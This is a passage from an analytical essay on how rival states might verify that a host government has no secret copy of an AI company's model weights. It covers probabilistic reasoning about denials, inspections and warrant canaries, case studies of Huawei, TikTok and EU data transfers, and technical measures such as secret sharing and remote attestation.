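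The 98 per cent is an assumption, but the result doesn't depend much on it. If companies whose government had access denied it only 90 per cent of the time, a denial would lower the state's belief that the government has access to 27.8 per cent. It matters more that some companies also refuse to answer when their government has no access. A Google spokesman, asked about the British notice, declined to say whether any government had sought a back door to its customers' data, though he said that Google could not read its encrypted backups. If a tenth of companies without government access refused on principle and the 98 per cent figure still held, a denial would slightly raise the state's suspicion, to 31.8 per cent.

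An inspection provides better evidence if it has a real chance of finding a secret transfer. Suppose inspectors would detect 20 per cent of such transfers, perhaps through a gap in the server logs or an engineer's nervousness. Of the 300 guilty cases, 240 would pass, as would all 700 innocent ones. A clean report would therefore lower the probability of a secret transfer from 30 per cent to 240 / 940, or 25.5 per cent.

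A state might want to reduce its suspicion to 5 per cent before accepting serious limits on its own AI work. The inspection would then have to detect about 88 per cent of transfers, missing no more than about 37 of the 300 guilty cases. If the state's initial suspicion were 60 per cent instead of 30, the inspection would have to detect more than 96 per cent.

These figures assume no false alarms, but real inspectors would sometimes mistake an ordinary backup for a transfer. If they raised a false alarm in 5 per cent of innocent cases, a clean report would lower the belief only to 26.5 per cent. An alarm would raise it to 63 per cent, which is far from proof, and the two governments would have to argue about what the inspectors had seen.

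### Why repeated inspections add so little

If ten inspections each had an independent 20 per cent chance of catching a transfer, a guilty host would pass all of them about 11 per cent of the time. Ten passes would lower the state's suspicion to 4.4 per cent, below the target, while nine would leave it slightly above.

The chances of detection on each visit would not be independent, because the same host government issues the visas, controls the sites and can put the same people under the same secrecy orders. If it has hidden the copy in a military building that the inspectors can't enter, every visit to the company will miss it. The host also learns from each visit which questions the inspectors ask and which logs they read.

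How much this matters depends on how the host hides the file. In each case below, a single inspection finds 20 per cent of secret copies.

| How the host hides a secret copy | Chance that at least one of ten inspections finds it | Belief in access after ten clean inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Each inspection has a fresh 20% chance | 89% | 4.4% |
| Half the time the copy is out of the inspectors' reach; otherwise each visit has a 40% chance | 50% | 17.7% |
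| Four times in five the copy is out of reach; otherwise the first visit finds it | 20% | 25.5% |

The last two rows are probably more realistic, because a government that hid a copy would not keep moving it back within the inspectors' reach. Extra denials have the same weakness, since one from the foreign ministry adds almost nothing to the company's if the intelligence service has told neither of them the truth.

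A verifier would gain more from evidence that the host can't shape, such as a defector's account, its own intelligence or press coverage. If half of all secret transfers leaked within a year, a year without a leak would lower a 30 per cent suspicion to 17.6 per cent, a larger drop than a clean inspection would produce. But nobody knows the real proportion, because transfers that stayed secret can't be counted. The Apple notice took a month to reach a newspaper, and Yahoo's name took about six years. A verifier should expect fewer leaks where officials and journalists risk long prison sentences, and fewer still if only a handful of people know.

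### Warrant canaries

Some companies have tried to get around secrecy orders by publishing a *warrant canary*, a regular statement that they have received no secret demand. If a company receives one, it stops publishing the statement, and readers can infer why.

Canaries have occasionally worked. Riseup, a collective that runs email accounts for activists, let its canary expire in late 2016. In February 2017 it explained that it had received two sealed FBI warrants with secrecy orders.

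Other disappearances have been harder to interpret. Apple said in its first transparency report, in November 2013, that it had never received an order under Section 215 of the Patriot Act. Later reports left that statement out. Apple may have received an order, or it may have been responding to new Justice Department rules on reporting national security demands, issued after the first report. Reddit, the discussion site, dropped a similar statement in 2016, and its chief executive said only that he had been advised not to comment either way.

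Canaries rest on the legal theory that the US government can order a company to keep quiet but can't force it to lie, because the First Amendment generally protects people from compelled speech. No American court appears to have decided whether this protection covers canaries. A judge could reasonably hold that a company discloses an order if it arranges for its silence to signal one and then goes silent. Twitter's 2023 loss in a federal appeals court favours the government, though the case was not specifically about canaries. The court upheld the government's power to stop Twitter from publishing exact numbers of national security demands, including zero where that was true.

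Publishing a warrant canary is even riskier in other countries. A 2015 Australian law on warrants for journalists' phone and internet records makes it a crime to reveal that such a warrant exists or that it doesn't. The British ban on disclosing a notice's existence might also cover removing a canary, and Britain has no equivalent of the First Amendment. A Chinese company that published a canary would probably risk trouble with the government even before it received a demand.

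The same arithmetic applies to a canary. Suppose a company whose host government had access to its weights would let its canary lapse 30 per cent of the time. Otherwise it might not know about the copy, might be cooperating willingly, or might decide that the legal risk was too great. If innocent companies never let a canary lapse, one that is still in place lowers an initial suspicion of 30 per cent to 23.1 per cent. If a tenth of innocent companies drop theirs anyway, perhaps because a new lawyer dislikes the wording, a canary still in place lowers the suspicion to 25 per cent, and a missing one raises it only to 56 per cent. The percentages are guesses, but if they are roughly right, a canary is worth about as much as one weak inspection and far more than a plain denial.

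The canary would also have to refer to the weights of a particular model. A large American AI company probably can't say that it has received no national security demands, since governments want its customers' data. It would instead have to say that no agency has a copy of that model's weights. The statement could not cover Claude Gov or OpenAI's o3, which government users already run on classified systems by agreement. The canary could work only once for each model, because after it lapsed, the verifier could not learn from it whether the host had returned or deleted the weights.

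### Transparency reports

Companies regularly publish transparency reports that count the demands they receive from governments. The public can use these reports to see how much customer data the authorities ask for, but can learn almost nothing from them about government access to weights, because a government needs to obtain a model only once.

Suppose a company receives 40 national security demands for customers' data in a year and one for the weights of its best model. In the narrowest American reporting format it would publish "0–99", the same as it would have without the demand for weights. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the foreign state's suspicion stays at 30 per cent. An exact count would help only slightly, because outsiders could not tell whether the forty-first demand was for a model or for more customer data.

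The totals in the American bands cover only national security letters and FISA orders and directives. They omit weights a government obtains through an order under the Defense Production Act, a purchase contract or a voluntary transfer for safety testing, as well as anything an agency takes without telling the company. A useful report would have to list every copy of the weights that had left the company's control, for whatever reason, but a secrecy order could force the company to leave one out, and the list would still look complete.

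## Three attempts to rule out government access: Huawei, TikTok and EU data transfers

Several governments have already had to judge whether another government could gain access to a company's assets. Britain worried that China might use Huawei's equipment to spy on British phone networks or disrupt them, so it inspected Huawei's products. The United States worried that China could collect data about Americans through TikTok, so it forced a change in TikTok's ownership. The European Union worried that American intelligence agencies faced too few limits on accessing and using Europeans' personal data, and EU judges examined American law.

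None of these disputes concerned model weights. In each, the verifier worried about access that would last for years, such as access to a phone network or a stream of data, whereas a government needs to copy a weights file only once.

### Britain's inspection centre for Huawei

By 2010 Huawei, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, was an important supplier to British phone companies. That November it opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, under an arrangement with the British government. Huawei promised to let the centre's engineers examine the products it sold to these companies, including the source code, the human-readable form of the software.

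The centre belonged to Huawei's British subsidiary, but British officials controlled who could work there. According to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019*, the centre had 38 staff at the end of 2018, all of whom needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. One recruit failed the vetting and had to leave.

The oversight board had supervised the centre since 2014. Its chairman, Ciaran Martin, ran the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of the intelligence agency GCHQ that helps defend British networks. A senior Huawei executive was deputy chairman, and the other members came from government and the telecoms industry. The accountants Ernst & Young checked each year whether the centre could work independently of Huawei's headquarters. Their audit for 2018 found one minor problem, with the delivery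 of information and equipment.

The centre's staff could see far more than a foreign government's inspectors usually can. Huawei had approved the building to hold all its source code, and the centre's engineers completed 39 product evaluations in 2018. NCSC's technical director also took a team to Huawei's sites in Shenzhen and Shanghai.

### What the Banbury engineers found

The centre tested whether Huawei's products were secure and well made. The board's four objectives for it were to evaluate products, keep the government and operators informed, improve its own techniques, and help Huawei's developers write better software. They did not include finding out whether Chinese officials had given Huawei orders, and the board noted that it had no standing in Huawei's wider corporate strategy.

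The board's confidence fell over time. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* stated that the centre had provided assurance that the risks to national security were "sufficiently mitigated". In the board's *2017 Annual Report*, which covers 2017–18, this became "only limited assurance". The board kept that rating in March 2019 and added that Huawei had made no material progress on the problems it had described the year before.

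Those problems mostly came from bad engineering. In 2018 the centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to British operators, including default passwords and well-known programming errors. Newer versions still had some of the flaws found in earlier evaluations. NCSC did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects, but that judgement covered only the flaws the engineers had found, and they may have missed others.

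The engineers also could not confirm that the source code they read in Banbury matched the software running in British phone masts. Network equipment runs a *binary*, the machine instructions that a program called a compiler produces from source code. To check the match, the centre tried to build the product itself and compare its binary with the one in use, a test called binary equivalence. Huawei's build process made this nearly impossible, because some of its tools produced different output from the same input and some of its build machines still contained files from earlier work. The centre had managed a repeatable build for one product, a piece of broadband equipment, but no British operator could use that version on its network.

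Huawei (2019) drew a much more favourable conclusion, saying that the board's report confirmed there were no "backdoors" in its equipment and that its "front doors" were always open to inspectors. The claim of openness was fair, since few companies show a foreign government so much. But the board had not certified that there were no back doors, and it could not have done so without knowing that the code it had checked was the code in use. With hundreds of accidental flaws to exploit, a Chinese agency might not have needed a deliberate back door, and a deliberate one could have looked like another mistake.

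### The removal decision of 2020

In January 2020 the British government decided to let Huawei keep a limited role in the country's 5G networks. It barred the company from their most sensitive parts and capped its share of the rest at 35 per cent. On 14 July the government reversed that decision and told operators to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment after the end of that year. It gave them until the end of 2027 to remove what they had installed.

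The stated reason was a change in Huawei's supply chain. In May the United States had restricted chipmakers worldwide from using American technology to make Huawei-designed chips. NCSC concluded that Huawei would have to redesign its products around unfamiliar components, and that NCSC could no longer be confident of managing the risks. Ministers were also under strong pressure from Washington and from members of their own party. Britain did not announce that it had caught Huawei carrying out an order from Beijing.

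Ernst & Young again found no major concern about the centre's independence, according to Digital Watch's *UK Huawei Oversight Board issues annual report*. The HCSEC Oversight Board again offered only limited assurance. The board published its seventh annual report, *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board Annual Report*, in 2021.

Ten years of inspections gave Britain detailed knowledge of Huawei's weaknesses. The NCSC regarded finding so many defects as a sign that the system was working, and said that even the limited assurance it could give depended largely on what the centre had learned. The inspections helped Britain manage equipment it had already installed, but they did not settle whether to trust Huawei, and a decision in Washington overtook them.

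### Project Texas

TikTok's parent, ByteDance, began in China and still has large operations there. In August 2020, President Trump ordered ByteDance to sell the assets that supported TikTok in the United States. The Biden administration then negotiated with the company over a national security agreement that might make a sale unnecessary. TikTok called its side of the plan Project Texas, after the state where its partner, the software company Oracle, was based.

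*TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2024), the D.C. Circuit appeals court's judgment on the later TikTok law, describes the final proposal of August 2022. TikTok would move its American operations into a separate subsidiary, TikTok U.S. Data Security, and the government would approve the subsidiary's key managers. The names, passwords and other personal details of American users would count as "protected data", which ByteDance could see only under special procedures. ByteDance could still receive public posts and some other types of data.

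Oracle would host the American service and inspect its source code, including the algorithm that chooses which videos each user sees. The government could order TikTok to shut down in the United States in some circumstances, for example if the company used code that Oracle had not reviewed. TikTok called this power a "kill switch" and said that no comparable agreement had included such a severe remedy.

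Oracle and the new subsidiary would have done most of the checking, and the government would have relied on their reports and its own limited monitoring. After more than two years of talks, officials rejected the plan because some American data would still have gone to China, ByteDance's executives would still have directed parts of the business, and the government doubted that it could monitor compliance.

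TikTok carried out much of the plan anyway. It moved the American platform to Oracle's cloud and gave Oracle access to its code. Press reports later suggested that ByteDance employees had misused American users' data even after the subsidiary was set up, and that ByteDance kept considerable control over the subsidiary. The US government cited those reports as one reason for its distrust.

In April 2024 Congress passed a law barring American companies from distributing or hosting TikTok starting 19 January 2025 unless ByteDance sold it. TikTok challenged the law as a violation of free speech.

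### What the two courts said about trust

The D.C. Circuit upheld the law on 6 December 2024. It accepted that Project Texas would have reduced the danger to some extent, but the government lacked "the requisite trust" that ByteDance and its subsidiary would comply in good faith, and was not confident that it had the visibility and resources to monitor them. The court held that it could "neither fault nor second guess" the government on these points.

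The court considered Oracle's inspection of TikTok's code in some detail. The Justice Department said that the code ran to about two billion lines and that Oracle expected a full review to take three years. TikTok answered that Oracle could use standard methods to speed up the work, and that the agreement required an initial review within 180 days. The court treated this as a difference of judgement for the government to resolve. Officials also argued that even if Oracle could verify every line, China might exert influence through the platform's commercial features in ways a code review would not reveal.

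The shutdown power had a similar weakness, because the government could use it only after certain breaches and doubted that it would notice them. The government also wanted to act on its own intelligence, which the proposed agreement did not allow.

The government admitted that it had no specific intelligence that China had made TikTok manipulate content in the United States. The court said that either China had not done so or the government had been unable to detect it. The judges found it striking that TikTok never directly denied manipulating content at China's direction, and they relied on the government's evidence that ByteDance had censored content outside China in response to Chinese demands.

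The court overstated Chinese law when it wrote that the Cybersecurity Law requires Chinese companies to give the state full access to their data, which goes well beyond the law's duty to provide technical support. This probably made little difference to the outcome, because the judges mainly deferred to the government's assessment of the risk.

In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland*, decided on 17 January 2025, the US Supreme Court upheld the law on narrower grounds, relying on the government's interest in keeping Americans' data from China. The justices noted that data sharing between ByteDance and TikTok was hard to monitor, and that ByteDance had refused to stop collecting American users' data or sending it to China to train the algorithm. They held that the government could act on a reasonable inference that China might obtain the data, and that Congress did not have to choose the mildest remedy.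 They did not find that China had obtained the data. They treated Chinese law as requiring ByteDance to help with intelligence work, and did not discuss the dispute over what Article 7 means.

TikTok told the Supreme Court that China was unlikely to demand the data, because China had better ways to get such information. The justices replied that courts owe "substantial deference" to Congress's predictions. They set aside the government's classified evidence and decided the case on the public record.

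Justice Neil Gorsuch went further on verification in a solo opinion. He thought the size and complexity of TikTok's software might make it impossible for investigators to detect violations of a ban on sending data abroad. He also thought criminal penalties for TikTok's American staff would do little to deter Chinese agents, and noted that effective enforcement might require the US government to monitor Americans' data itself.

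These judgments are weaker evidence than they might appear that Project Texas would have failed. The courts decided whether Congress could lawfully act on its fears, and they gave the government's assessment great weight because the subject was national security. Neither court tested Oracle's review or heard independent experts on whether it would have worked. The judgments do show that the United States would not accept a strong inspection arrangement from a company it believed China could command, even with the servers and most of the inspectors on American soil. Chinese officials could cite the same reasoning if Washington offered assurances about an American AI company.

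### TikTok under new owners

After the Supreme Court's ruling, President Trump repeatedly postponed enforcement of the law, and in September 2025 he approved a framework for a sale. In January 2026 TikTok announced an American joint venture. Mynavi News' *TikTok、米国事業の移管を完了* (2026) reports that Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi-backed investor MGX each took 15 per cent. ByteDance kept 19.9 per cent, and other investors hold the rest. TikTok's chief executive sits on the venture's seven-member board.

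Many of the safeguards came from Project Texas. Oracle still stores American users' data, auditors still examine the source code, and outside specialists review the security programme. The venture is also to retrain the recommendation algorithm on American data and decide for itself which content to remove.

ByteDance appears to have kept the underlying algorithm and licensed it to the venture, according to MacCarthy and Schonander's *Mandated TikTok Transparency is Needed to Protect US Users* (2026). They argue that the licence might restrict what the venture can change, and that retraining might not remove every bias in the original algorithm. The licence terms were unpublished as of February 2026, and they wanted the venture to release them and let independent researchers test the platform.

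The 2024 law requires a sale to end any cooperation with ByteDance over the algorithm, but it lets the president decide whether a sale qualifies. In July 2026 Justice Department lawyers concluded that federal employees could use TikTok on government devices again, despite a 2022 ban. A Techdirt post criticised this conclusion because the ban covers services from companies ByteDance owns, and ByteDance still held a large stake.

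The American government went from rejecting Project Texas to allowing TikTok back on government phones. It changed the app's owners and accepted the result, without publishing evidence that ByteDance had behaved well.

### Schrems II and the American redress system

EU law restricts companies from sending personal data to countries that do not protect it properly. Companies can send data freely to a country if the European Commission, the EU's executive, decides that its protection is "essentially equivalent" to the EU's. Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, has twice persuaded the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, to strike down such a decision about the United States. The court annulled the approval of Safe Harbour in 2015 and that of its successor, Privacy Shield, in July 2020, according to eucrim, a journal of European criminal law.

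The second judgment, known as Schrems II, was based on what American law allowed. The judges found that Section 702 and Executive Order 12333 did not limit surveillance of foreigners to what was strictly necessary, and that Europeans had no independent court to hear their complaints. Privacy Shield had given them an ombudsperson in the State Department, but the judges were not satisfied that this official was independent of the government or could give binding orders to the intelligence agencies.

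The judges relied on the Commission's description of American law and on the findings of an Irish court, which had heard expert witnesses. They did not need to know whether any agency had read Schrems's data. They also pointed out that a contract between a European company and an American one cannot bind the US government. An AI company's contractual promise to keep its weights from its own government would not bind that government either.

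President Biden responded in October 2022 with Executive Order 14086, which told the intelligence agencies to collect only what was necessary and proportionate. It also gave Europeans a way to complain. An official in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence examines each complaint, and the complainant can appeal to the new Data Protection Review Court. Its judges come from outside the government, can see classified records and can issue binding orders. A security-cleared lawyer argues the complainant's side.

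The complainant doesn't have to prove that any surveillance took place. In every case the review court replies that it either found no violation or ordered a suitable remedy, without saying which, so the complainant can't tell whether there was surveillance. If a foreign state received that reply about a company's weights, it would learn nothing about whether the government had access, because the reply would be the same either way.

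The Commission approved the new arrangement, the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, in July 2023. More than 3,700 organisations had joined by November 2026, according to *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026).

### The Latombe case

Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament acting as a private citizen, asked the EU's General Court, which sits below the Court of Justice, to annul the Commission's approval. He argued that the review court depended on the American executive and that the agencies could collect data in bulk without prior authorisation.

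The General Court rejected his case on 3 September 2025. According to SCL's *EU General Court rejects legal challenge to EU-US data transfer framework*, the General Court accepted that the review court's independence had enough safeguards, including a rule that its judges could be dismissed only for valid reasons. It thought that reviewing bulk collection after the event could be sufficient. It also relied on the Commission's duty to monitor American practice and to change or withdraw its approval if necessary.

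The judges assessed American law as it stood when the Commission adopted its decision in 2023. EU Law Analysis (2025) points out that the Court of Justice had previously judged such decisions on the situation at the time of the court case. Because the General Court used the 2023 date, it could disregard Trump's removal in January 2025 of the Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, the agency meant to review the complaints system. The removals left the board with too few members to conduct official business.

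Schrems, founder of the privacy group noyb, said in its *EU-US Data Transfers* that Latombe's challenge was narrow and that a broader review should produce a different result, especially if it covered Trump's use of executive orders. His objection has some force, because the framework depends heavily on an executive order that a president can change without Congress.

Latombe appealed on 31 October 2025, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-703/25 P* (2025). The Court of Justice had not ruled by 19 November 2026, when Duball reported on the case. Its ruling may not settle the matter, because it could in principle dismiss the case on the ground that Latombe had no right to sue. The General Court examined his arguments without first deciding that question, as Lewis Silkin's *Transatlantic trouble* (2025) explains.

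The US Supreme Court ruled in 2026 that Trump could dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) without giving a reason. The FTC enforces companies' promises under the framework, and the European Commission had relied on the FTC's independence when it approved the framework. In July, the board of EU data protection authorities asked the European Commission to review the framework. A European Commission official told the conference that Duball attended that the ruling mainly affected the commercial rules, not government access to data. Schrems was preparing a new challenge based partly on the ruling. He also remains concerned about surveillance, because collection continues despite the lapse of Section 702.

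The EU does not apply quite the same test to its own members' intelligence services. In October 2020 the Court of Justice held that EU law covers national rules that make telecoms companies hand over data, but not surveillance that an agency carries out without involving the companies. If a French agency secretly copied the weights of a French AI company, the company would probably have to rely on French law and the European Convention on Human Rights for protection.

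### The verifier's home advantage

In all three cases, much of what the verifier wanted to protect was on its own territory, an advantage it would lack with model weights. Huawei's equipment ran in networks that British companies operated, TikTok's American users and servers were in the United States, and the European data came from Europe. Britain could remove the equipment, Congress could ban the app, and EU regulators could stop the transfers.

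An AI company in state A trains its model at home and can keep the weights there indefinitely. If state B suspects that A's intelligence service has copied them, B has no servers in its territory to inspect, no data flow to cut off and no equipment to remove. It can threaten to withdraw from an agreement or restrict the company's business in B, but neither would undo the copying.

The verifiers also had something the other side badly wanted. Huawei opened its source code to inspection because it wanted to sell to British operators, TikTok accepted Oracle's inspectors because it wanted to keep 170 million American users, and the US government created the review court because thousands of companies needed European data. An AI company that earns little in B has much less reason to let B's inspectors in.

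### A year of data and a single copy

A continuing flow gives inspectors many chances to notice it. Suppose that on any given day an inspector has a 1 per cent chance of detecting an illicit transfer of data. If the company sends data every day for a year, and the chances on different days are independent, the probability that the inspector detects at least one transfer is:

1 − 0.99^365 = 97.4%

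If the company hands over a weights file once, the probability of detecting the transfer is 1 per cent. As with repeated inspections, the real chances would not be independent, so 97.4 per cent is too optimistic for the data. This does not raise the chance of detecting the single copy.

Detection also limits the harm less for model weights than for user data. If regulators discover a leak of user data after 100 days, they can still protect the data users produce afterwards. If inspectors discover that an agency copied a model's weights 100 days ago, the agency has been able to use the whole model since then and can keep using it. Inspectors would also have to find any further copies the agency had made.

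However, models become outdated, so a government that wants a leading company's best model has to obtain each new version and risk detection each time. If the company releases four models a year and the chance of detection is still 1 per cent each time, the probability of catching at least one copy in a year rises to 3.9 per cent. That is still low, but an inspection scheme has more value if it covers a company's future models and not just one file.

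### Inspecting products

The comparison that the Banbury engineers couldn't make for Huawei's software is easy for a weights file, which doesn't pass through a complicated build process each time a company installs it. An inspector can compute a *hash*, a short number that changes if any part of the file changes, and confirm that the models on two servers are identical.

But State B couldn't use this to find out whether there is another copy in a building it can't enter, because that copy would have the same hash as the original. Britain wanted to know only whether the equipment in its networks matched the equipment its engineers had examined.

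B could instead inspect the software that stores and protects the weights, to look for a hidden way to copy them. The Huawei experience suggests that this would be worthwhile, because a team of 38 people found serious flaws that neither the customers nor, apparently, Huawei had dealt with. B could ask the AI company to repair any flaws its inspectors found, but the repairs would hinder only intruders, not an official who had the company's help.

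Inspectors of weights would also need to work quickly. Huawei's centre aimed to examine each product once every two years, but many AI models stay at the frontier for less time than that. B's team would have to be in place before training ended, because someone could send out a copy of the weights that same day.

### Changing who controls the company

The TikTok sale was meant to remove China's influence by replacing the people it could pressure. Selling an AI company would do less to prevent government access to its weights, because a sale does not delete any copies that the old host government already has. The former parent may also keep a copy, as ByteDance appears to have kept its algorithm. The United States could accept this in TikTok's case because its main concerns were Americans' data and what they saw on the app, and retraining the algorithm on American servers at least partly addressed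 the second. Retraining would not help a state worried that another government could run the original model.

New owners also don't change the law where a company operates. If investors from B bought an AI company in A, its engineers and data centres would still be subject to A's courts, police and secrecy orders. Moving the whole company to B would end A's authority over it but put it under B's, and A would then want the assurance that B had wanted. Two rivals are unlikely to exchange their leading AI companies to solve this problem.

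The more useful lesson from the TikTok case comes from the US government's objection to the shutdown power. The government rejected this remedy because it could use it only after proving a breach, which it did not expect to detect. A treaty that let B suspend its obligations once it had proved that A held the weights would have the same flaw.

### Judging the host's laws

B could study A's laws without A's permission, as the EU's judges did with American law, and could do so again whenever the laws changed. This would show whether A's government had a legal way to demand weights, and whether a company could challenge such a demand in an independent court.

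B can learn from A's laws when to worry, but those laws can't establish that A has no copy of the weights. The court in Schrems II needed no evidence of actual misuse because it was deciding whether Europeans had adequate legal protection. B would have to learn what officials did, because an agency could break a law that banned it from taking weights.

Legal review is also slow. The Court of Justice struck down Privacy Shield four years after the Commission approved it. The judgment still had a practical effect, because European companies could then stop sending data. If a court ruled four years after a government copied a model, the model would probably be obsolete by then.

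The review court that the United States created for Europeans could be more useful to a foreign verifier than the European judgments, because its judges can see classified records. A similar body could hear a complaint that an agency held a company's weights and order the agency to destroy them. But the same government would appoint the judges, decide which records they receive and be able to abolish the body by changing an order. B would also learn nothing from a reply worded like those that Europeans receive.

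## Technical locks that would also bind the host government

Although a court order can't break encryption, it can compel the people who hold the key, make the chips or write the software. For any technical lock on a company's weights, a foreign verifier therefore has to ask whom the host government would need to compel to open it, and whether it could compel them.

### Splitting a key among five holders

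If a company in state A encrypts its weights and keeps the key, A's officials can get the weights by compelling the company. *Secret sharing*, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir described in 1979, splits the key into shares, and a set number of holders must combine theirs to recover it. Suppose there are five holders and any three can recover the key. If the company and a bank are in state A and the other three holders are abroad, A's officials cannot recover the key by compelling only the holders in A.

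The method relies on the fact that three points determine a parabola but two do not. The company draws a random parabola that crosses the vertical axis at the value of the key, and gives each holder one point on the curve. Real systems use very large numbers and keep only the remainder after dividing by a large prime, but an example with the prime 11 can be worked by hand.

Let the key be 5 and the curve be:

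f(x) = 5 + 2x + 2x² (remainder after dividing by 11)

The five shares are the values at x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which are 9, 6, 7, 1 and 10.

If A's officials seize the first two shares, 9 and 6, they know two points on the curve, but for every possible key from 0 to 10 there is exactly one curve through both points. If the key were 0, the curve would be 4x + 5x². If it were 8, the curve would be 8 + 3x + 9x². The company chose the curve at random, so all eleven keys are still equally likely, and a faster computer would not help the officials narrow them down. A third share would reveal the key, because three times the first share, minus three times the second, plus the third is 16, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 11.

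A real key might have 2^256 possible values, and someone with two shares could not rule out any of them. To get another share, A's government would have to compel, bribe or rob one of the three holders abroad, so B would object to any holder in a country friendly to A.

A might object too, because the three foreign holders could recover the key without anyone in A. They would still need the encrypted file, but B's spies might steal that. If the key required four shares instead of three, neither group could recover it alone. But any two holders could then make the file permanently useless by refusing to cooperate or losing their shares.

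Secret sharing protects only one encrypted file. It doesn't let the foreign state confirm that the company deleted the unencrypted original, or that nobody copied the key when the company created it. The method suits a model that both states have agreed to shelve, because nobody needs to open the file for months.

### A model in use

A model needs its weights in readable form to run. Methods for computing on encrypted numbers exist, but according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper on running AI models securely, they were not mature enough for models of this size. The five holders would therefore have to release the key to a machine in A, and they could not control what happened to the weights after that. They could refuse to release the key at the next restart, but an agency might have copied the weights by then.

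*Confidential computing* is meant to close this gap with chip features that keep data encrypted except inside a protected part of the processor. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes how the American chip maker AMD does this. A small security processor on the chip creates a separate memory encryption key for each protected system and never gives it to the software that manages the machine. An administrator with full control of the server can switch the protected system off but can't read its memory.

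AI models mostly run on separate accelerator chips, so the protection has to cover those too. On the Nvidia systems described in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the hardware also encrypts the links between the main processor and the accelerators, and among the accelerators themselves.

### Remote attestation, step by step

A key holder in another country can't see whether a server in A has these features switched on. With *remote attestation*, the chip signs a statement of which code it is running, and the holder can check that statement from abroad. AMD's version works roughly as follows.

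1. As the protected system loads, the security processor computes a hash of each piece of it, combined with the hash of everything before. The final value is called the measurement. It changes if anyone alters a single byte or loads the pieces in a different order.
2. The key holder sends a random number. The protected system requests a report that includes this number, so that nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.
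3. The security processor signs the report with a key derived from secrets that AMD fused into that chip in the factory.
4. The key holder obtains certificates from AMD and checks that they connect the signature to AMD's master key, and that AMD has not revoked them.
5. The key holder compares the measurement with the value for software it has already approved. It also checks that debugging is off and that the chip's built-in software is recent enough.

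The report can also contain the fingerprint of an encryption key that the protected system has just made. The holder can then encrypt its share so that only that system can read it. If three holders did this, the system could rebuild the weights key inside protected memory, and no person in A would ever have it. The system could also generate the weights key there, which would remove the worry about who saw it when it was created.

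A foreign verifier would learn from this that a genuine AMD chip had started a particular piece of software. The verifier must have studied that software beforehand to know that it has no function for exporting weights. Asad and colleagues stress that a measurement identifies software but doesn't show how it behaves, so a report on software with a back door would look just as valid. The measurement also leaves out anything loaded after startup, such as programs from a disk or a network, unless the approved software checks it.

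Attestation covers one machine at a time, so the verifier would learn nothing about an ordinary server in the next room that held the same weights.

### Who signs the statement

Confidential computing replaces trust in a cloud company and its staff with what Asad and colleagues call "concentrated trust in one" party, the chip maker. These researchers work for a confidential computing company, so they have no obvious reason to exaggerate this problem. A chip maker could certify a key for a chip that doesn't exist, or supply built-in software with a hidden weakness, and the five steps above would still succeed.

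AMD, Intel and Nvidia are all American companies. If the United States is the host government, the people it would have to compel are on its own territory. A chip maker might fight such an order in court, but a secrecy order could keep China from hearing about it. If China is the host government, it would find an American chip maker much harder to compel. But China would then be running its best models on hardware whose maker is subject to American law, and might fear a back door. If Chinese companies used Chinese chips instead, the chip maker would fall under China's National Intelligence Law, and the United States would face the same risk of a secret order that China faces when the United States is the host.

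Adding more signers protects against government interference only if they answer to different governments. On the Nvidia systems, a remote party checks one statement signed by Intel about the main processor and another signed by Nvidia about the accelerator. This protects against a failure at one company, but both are subject to American law. If a server needed approval from both an American and a Chinese signer, either government would find it harder to falsify the result. The accelerator would still hold the readable weights, though, and a flaw in that one chip could expose them regardless of the signatures.

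In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya doubts that rival states can overcome this problem. He thinks it unlikely that states will trust commercial suppliers to resist foreign governments, "let alone their own governments". He notes that researchers in nuclear arms control spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple circuits. Researchers have also shown that someone in a chip factory could plant a flaw that is almost impossible to find, even with an electron microscope. He recommends that the field largely give up on processors that both rival states trust.

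### When the host government has the machine

Confidential computing protects a customer from the company that runs the server's software. Asad and colleagues explain that AMD's design still assumes that whoever physically holds the running machine won't attack the hardware. That assumption is reasonable for an ordinary business, since a cloud company has little to gain from taking its own servers apart. But B can't rely on it, because A's government can enter any building in A and has its own specialists and equipment.

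The concern is practical. According to SecurityWeek, a team from Purdue University and Georgia Tech with physical access to machines extracted secret keys from Intel's and AMD's protected environments in 2025, and showed that this also undermined Nvidia's attestation. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) described the method as cheap and uncomplicated, and reported that it defeated the latest protections from all three companies. If university researchers could do this, B should assume that a major intelligence service can.

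The most recent assessment, *TEE Anchor* (2026), attributes the problem to how current processors encrypt memory and concludes that fixing it requires changing the hardware. It also notes that the attacks require physical access to the machine, so servers in a well-guarded data centre are safer. That reassures a cloud customer but not B, because A's government could order the guards to let it in.

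AMD has begun to respond with newer chips that can hide even the encrypted data from the management software, and with reports that now show whether a check against one type of physical tampering took place at start-up. These changes make attacks harder, but AMD still doesn't promise that the design will stop physical attacks.

Earlier reviews of verification reached similar conclusions. Scher and Thiergart thought that existing AI chips might not be secure enough against well-resourced states. Baker and colleagues judged that the security features of 2025's AI chips and the next generation "appear unlikely to be robust". They cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in such technologies from Intel and AMD, and note that companies usually can't repair a hardware flaw after manufacture. In their example, replacing four million accelerators at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

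Attestation can still be useful to B if B doesn't rely on it alone. A's agencies would need to physically tamper with a particular machine, and B could try to detect that with cameras, seals and its own guards. Cankaya assumes that any such system will need physical monitoring for the foreseeable future.

### A public log of approved software

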